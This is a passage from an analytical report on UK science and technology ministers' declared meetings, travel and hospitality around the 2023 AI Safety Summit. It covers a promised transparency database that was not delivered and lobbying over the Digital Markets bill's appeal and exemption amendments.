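The eight rows in the table above come from three separate files, and ruling out further meetings at the Home Office, the culture department and the Foreign Office required opening three more. Before the summit, the Committee on Standards in Public Life had recommended that the Cabinet Office fix this by collecting every department's returns in one accessible, searchable database.

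Sunak's government accepted the idea and said the Cabinet Office was developing such a database for meetings, gifts, hospitality and travel. It also said it would look to move from quarterly to monthly publication once the system was running. Parliament's Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee welcomed the plan and said it would watch its progress.

Labour won the general election in July 2024. Spotlight on Corruption found that by December the new government had made no public commitment to the database. It had promised only a central register of ministers' gifts and hospitality, and had said it would continue to publish records of meetings every quarter.

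The government has published gifts and hospitality in a central register since July 2024, but DBT, the business department, still publishes its ministers' meetings and travel itself, according to its transparency page. DSIT was still updating a dataset of its own in March 2026, so the plan that Sunak's government accepted had evidently not replaced the departmental files by then.

A database would have made the summit meetings much easier to find, because a search for 2 November 2023 could have shown the entries for Dowden, Sunak and McLean together. The Cabinet Office would also have had to standardise company names, since its file has "Scale" and "Open AI" where DSIT's files have "Scale AI" and "OpenAI". A search would still have missed any meeting Donelan or Camrose held at Bletchley Park that DSIT had not entered.

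## After the summit: travel, hospitality and the digital markets bill

Ten days after the summit ended, Donelan left for the United States on the most expensive trip that any DSIT minister declared that quarter. The travel file, DSIT (2024), lists visits to Washington, Houston, San Francisco and Seattle from 12 to 17 November and gives a cost of £16,455, which covers only her own travel, accommodation and meals. The stated purpose is "Meeting with stakeholders".

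### The United States visit

The meetings file records the visit in a single row, dated 13 November. It lists Google, YouTube, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, "Packard Enterprise" (almost certainly Hewlett Packard Enterprise), Stanford University and the Texas Medical Centre. The stated purpose refers to the UK's leadership on AI, the passage of the Online Safety Act and meetings with "US counterparts and DSIT stakeholders".

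The row doesn't show which companies attended the same meeting or which of them discussed AI. Its date is also unreliable, since the UK government's *UK Secretary of State makes her first visit to Houston* (2023) says Donelan was at the Texas Medical Center on 15 November. The row omits her meeting with NASA that day, probably because NASA is part of a foreign government.

Public sources show that Donelan also spoke at two events in Washington on 13 November that are not listed in the row. At the annual conference of the Family Online Safety Institute, she urged the United States to pass a law like the Online Safety Act. The other event was at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. According to the Houston press release, she would go on to San Francisco and Seattle later that week. Stanford, Google, Meta and YouTube are all near San Francisco, and Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters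 in the Seattle area, so she probably met them on 16 and 17 November.

UKTN's *Tech secretary calls for US to follow suit on online safety* (2023) reported during the trip that she planned to meet social media executives in Silicon Valley to discuss their part in making the new Act work. UKTN also expected her to discuss AI safety and investment with technology leaders. There appears to be no public account of what she and the companies discussed.

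The transcript of Donelan's Washington talk, the Brookings Institution's *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), is more informative about AI than the row. She said the agreement on testing models before release was especially important because she expected a new set of models within six months. She also said she had led the summit's discussion of societal harms, including disinformation and bias. The lack of any DSIT row for the summit is harder to justify given that she did much more than attend.

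### The other trips

DSIT ministers declared eight trips costing £32,551.66 in total, just over half of it for the American visit. Scully and Griffith declared none. The last column of the table below shows whom the minister declared meeting on the dates of each trip.

| Minister and dates | Destination and purpose | Cost | Meetings declared on those dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donelan, 12 to 17 November | United States, stakeholders | £16,455.00 | The single row described above |
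| Camrose, 8 to 11 November | Cape Town, GEO Ministerial Summit on Earth observation | £8,592.51 | None |
| Camrose, 11 to 14 December | Delhi, Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence | £3,726.81 | Amazon, OECD |
| Freeman, 5 to 7 November | Seville, European Space Council | £1,368.18 | None |
| Camrose, 11 to 14 October | Amsterdam and Geneva, AI and quantum | £1,177.16 | Nvidia, X (The Moonshot Factory), Inspired Minds!, British Academy, CERN |
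| Donelan, 4 December | Brussels, stakeholders | £560.00 | Centre for European Policy Studies, Virgin Media |
| Bhatti, 28 to 29 November | Tallinn, UK-Estonia tech partnership | £432.00 | YouTube, X, TikTok and Snap, in one row |
| Donelan, 28 November | Dublin, British-Irish conference | £240.00 | None |

The meetings file does not give locations, so any match between a meeting and a trip is an inference, though some are safe. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, is in Geneva, and Camrose's row includes a tour. The Amazon and OECD rows of 13 and 14 December both list the purpose as "To discuss Artificial Intelligence", which fits a trip to an international meeting on AI.

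Matching by date can also mislead. The British Academy is in London, but its roundtable took place on 12 October, in the middle of the same trip, so Camrose may have joined by video. Bhatti could have met the social media companies online or before he left for Tallinn.

The Delhi trip matters most for AI policy. Of the one-to-one meetings that DSIT ministers declared with the seven companies that had published safety policies, Camrose's with Amazon is the only one held after the summit with AI as its declared subject.

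### Hospitality and gifts

The hospitality file, DSIT (2024), lists 15 meals and receptions from 13 hosts, none of them a frontier AI company. Freeman and Scully declared ten between them, from hosts including the University of Oxford, BT and the British Museum. Donelan declared three, including a lunch with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder that DSIT sponsors. Camrose declared one, a dinner on 16 November with One Peak, a firm that invests in technology companies. Griffith also declared one, a lunch with the biotechnology investor Flagship Pioneering, and Bhatti declared no hospitality.

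The file lists the host but not the other guests, so a minister could meet many technology executives at a dinner without their names appearing. On 30 October, two days before the summit, Donelan had "Dinner and Drinks" with the City of London. This was probably the Mansion House dinner where she gave the keynote speech published as *Lord Mayor's Innovation and Technology Dinner*, although the published speech has no date that would confirm this.

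The meetings file sometimes lists the guests. Those at Griffith's lunch with Flagship Pioneering included AstraZeneca, GSK and the Wellcome Trust. The file has no row listing guests for Camrose's dinner with One Peak.

The hospitality file does not give values. The gifts file, as already noted, contains only nil returns.

Ministers' gifts and hospitality are now published in a monthly register covering the whole government. The web page for the Cabinet Office's *Register of Ministers’ Gifts and Hospitality* (2025) went up on 30 January 2025. The register lists gifts worth more than £140 and describes hospitality, with an estimated value where possible. The information is also published much sooner. The Cabinet Office added the December 2025 register on 29 January 2026, whereas DSIT did not publish hospitality from as early as 12 October 2023 until 21 March 2024. But the register does not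 cover meetings or travel, so it adds little for readers interested in AI companies, which had many meetings with DSIT's ministers in autumn 2023 but provided no declared hospitality.

### The change of subject

No DSIT entry for the quarter dated after 2 November names OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. Only four of the later entries mention AI: Donelan's American visit, Camrose's two December meetings, and Bhatti's meeting with the online marketplace Etsy, which also covered online safety and digital inclusion.

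This short gap does not show that relations broke down. The AI Safety Institute's staff could deal with the companies without any minister declaring it. Donelan met DeepMind about AI policy on 22 January 2024, according to DSIT (2024), which covers the following quarter.

The reshuffle also brought in two ministers with other priorities. None of Griffith's 17 rows lists AI as a purpose. The closest is a robotics roundtable about "Smart Mchines" [sic] on 20 November, his first declared day. About half of his rows concern life sciences, including meetings with Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, and most of the others cover space, research or investment. Of Bhatti's 13 rows, five concern the digital markets bill, three concern online safety and two concern the semiconductor industry in South Wales.

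### What the platforms and their challengers wanted

The bill let the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give a company "strategic market status" if it had substantial and entrenched power in a digital market. The CMA could then set rules, called conduct requirements, for how the company behaved and fine it for breaking them.

The main dispute was over appeals. The original bill provided for judicial review, in which a tribunal considers whether the regulator acted lawfully, reasonably and fairly. In an appeal on the merits, the tribunal can also decide whether the regulator's decision was right and substitute its own. A merits appeal gives a company more to argue about and usually takes longer.

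Stowell (2023), then chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, summarised the evidence from both sides in a letter to the business secretary in July 2023. The large technology firms said full merits appeals were their priority. Apple's witness objected to the regulator's "sweeping authority", and Amazon's witness argued that a new system was likely to produce mistakes that needed a stronger check.

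News publishers, the consumer organisation Which? and smaller companies that compete with the large platforms or depend on them wanted to keep judicial review. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, argued that the CMA understood complex digital systems better than a court would. The competition lawyer Damien Geradin said legal challenges typically took five years or more, by which time the complainant was bankrupt or the market had changed. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said merits appeals encouraged companies to fight at every step instead of cooperating.

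The two sides also disagreed about the "countervailing benefits exemption", which let a company defend a breach by showing that its conduct benefited consumers enough to outweigh the harm to competition. The original bill required the conduct to be "indispensable and proportionate" to those benefits. Critics feared the exemption would create a loophole, while Google said companies would rarely meet such a strict test. Stowell's committee backed judicial review and accepted the exemption, provided the threshold stayed high.

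### The November amendments

On 15 November, while Donelan was in Houston, the UK government tabled its amendments, which it described in *Changes to Digital Markets Bill introduced to ensure fairer competition* (2023). They would let companies appeal against fines on the merits, but judicial review would still apply to the CMA's other decisions. The CMA could impose a conduct requirement only if it was proportionate, and would have to explain how it expected consumers to benefit.

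The government also changed the exemption. In the Commons debate on 20 November, the Conservative MP Robert Buckland pointed out that it had removed the indispensability test. Bhatti said the threshold was just as high. In the same debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill* (2023), another Conservative, John Penrose, asked why large platforms should get a "special deal" on fines when companies fined by other economic regulators could challenge theirs only through judicial review. Bhatti replied that the size of the fines justified it. The government had said they could reach tens of billions of pounds.

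The large platforms had asked for merits appeals generally and got them for fines. They also got an explicit proportionality test and looser wording in the exemption. Their opponents had wanted no change at all, but kept judicial review for most decisions. Connected by Data cited Politico's description of the result as a "delicate balancing act", in which the government gave in to some but not all of the companies' demands.

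### Do the dates support a claim of influence?

Twelve rows in the meetings file are about the bill. The table lists them alongside the main public events, with parliamentary dates from Westminster Brief's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* for the House of Lords.

| Date | Meetings with DSIT ministers on the bill | Public events |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October | | Opponents of changes to the bill write to Sunak |
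| 30 October | Scully: no organisation named | |
| 6 November | Scully: Apple | |
| 15 November | | Government tables its amendments |
| 17 November | Bhatti: CMA | |
| 20 November | | Commons debates the amendments |
| 5 December | | Lords second reading |
| 6 December | Donelan: Match Group, Geradin Partners, Zoom, Yahoo, Epic Games, Gener8, Kelkoo | |
| 7 December | Donelan: Spotify | |
| 12 December | Bhatti: xigxag, Geradin Partners | |
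| 13 December | Donelan: CMA. Bhatti: ten news and publishing organisations. Bhatti: no organisation named | |
| 14 December | Bhatti: Skyscanner | |
| 18 December | Donelan: Amazon. Donelan: no organisation named | |
| 22 January | | Lords committee stage |

The three rows with blank organisation cells may well be meetings with Google, though the evidence is circumstantial. In DSIT's file for July to September 2024, one row with a blank organisation cell lists the meeting's purpose as hearing from "Google's UK Public Policy lead". Another comes between Apple and Amazon in a run of introductory meetings with technology companies. Apple, Amazon and Meta each have rows to themselves in both quarters' files, but no row in either file names Google alone.

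If Scully's unnamed visitor was Google, both meetings on the bill in the 16 days before the amendments were with large platforms that wanted the amendments. Even if it was not Google, Apple met a minister nine days before the government moved partly towards its position, and no challenger is known to have met a DSIT minister about the bill between 9 October and 15 November.

Scully's two meetings could have affected the final wording, but the idea of changing the bill was older than either. Which?'s *Letter to Prime Minister Regarding the Digital Markets Unit*, sent on 18 October, responded to reports that the government was considering a different appeal standard. Its signatories included Skyscanner, Kelkoo, Gener8 and the News Media Association, all of which later met a DSIT minister. The following day the Digital Competition Expert Panel (2023), whose members had recommended the new system,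 also wrote to Sunak to object.

Ministers' meetings were more balanced in the previous quarter. In September, Scully met Guardian Media Group about the bill, and Donelan discussed digital competition with Meta and digital markets with Spotify, a frequent critic of Apple. Both sides had therefore met DSIT ministers before the first reports of changes mentioned in the October letters.

The nine December meetings came too late to affect the amendments. They all took place between the second reading and committee stage in the Lords, so the companies were probably trying to influence what happened next. Their timing also makes the number of rows a misleading measure of access. Over the quarter, five rows list challengers or publishers and only two definitely list a large platform, but the challengers' meetings all came after the government had made its main concessions to the large platforms.

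A request in the Commons may have led to one of the December meetings. In the debate on 20 November, the Labour MP Grahame Morris asked Bhatti to meet the National Union of Journalists about payments to publishers for their work. On 13 December, Bhatti met the union and nine other organisations, including the Guardian, the Telegraph and the Financial Times. This does not prove that Morris's request led to the meeting, but the file gives even less indication of who asked for the others.

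The government said it had made its amendments after "extensive engagement across the technology industry". Two declared meetings in the five weeks before the amendments are too few to count as extensive, so most of the engagement must have happened earlier, with officials, or elsewhere in government. The business department shared responsibility for the bill, and Dowden, the deputy prime minister, also met Meta about it in December.

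In a later Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill*, Lord Faulks said judicial review had survived for most decisions "despite some heavy lobbying of the Government by big tech". The dates are consistent with lobbying having some effect, but they cannot show that a particular meeting changed a particular clause. Supporters of the amendments also had arguments that did not depend on the companies' interests. Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, argued that the exemption existed to protect consumers and that the new wording made it clearer.

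The argument continued into 2024. Camrose, who helped take the bill through the Lords, told peers that the government had "absolutely not" intended to water it down. His declarations for October to December 2023 contain no entry about the bill. Peers later voted to change the provisions on appeals and the exemption, which the News Media Association welcomed in *Peers Move To Strengthen New Regime For Digital Markets*. Donelan met Spotify about the bill again on 17 April, according to DSIT (2024), less than two weeks before MPs considered the Lords' changes.

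The bill became law that year, and the CMA has since given Google strategic market status in search. In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd was asked what contact the government had had with Google about that decision. She replied that ministers and officials had met the company on a range of topics, including the CMA's work on digital markets. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) reproduces her answer.
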